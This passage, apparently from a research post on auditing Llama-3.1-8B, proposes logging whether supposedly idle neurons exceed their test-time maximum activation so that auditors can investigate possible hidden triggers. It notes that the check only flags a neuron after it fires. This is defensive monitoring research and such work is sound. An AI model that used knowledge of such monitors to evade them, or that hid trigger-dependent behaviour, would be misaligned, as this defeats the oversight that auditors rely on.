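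However, full coverage is not feasible. Llama-3.1-8B has about 105 billion pairs of neurons, and a behaviour could depend on a combination of neurons that each look harmless alone. The same problem occurred with parameter decomposition in a much smaller model, where supposedly unimportant parts did great damage in certain combinations.

It takes less work to study the active parts closely and keep a simple record of the others. The model already computes every neuron's activation, so checking whether it exceeds the highest value seen in testing adds one comparison to a computation that uses 12,288 weights per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B. If a supposedly idle neuron became unusually active, auditors would have an example to investigate. The record also becomes more informative over time. If a neuron stays quiet for 10 billion tokens of real use, the upper limit on how often it fires is a thousand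 times lower than after 10 million test tokens. But this check would flag a neuron only after it had fired, so it can't replace a search for triggers before release.
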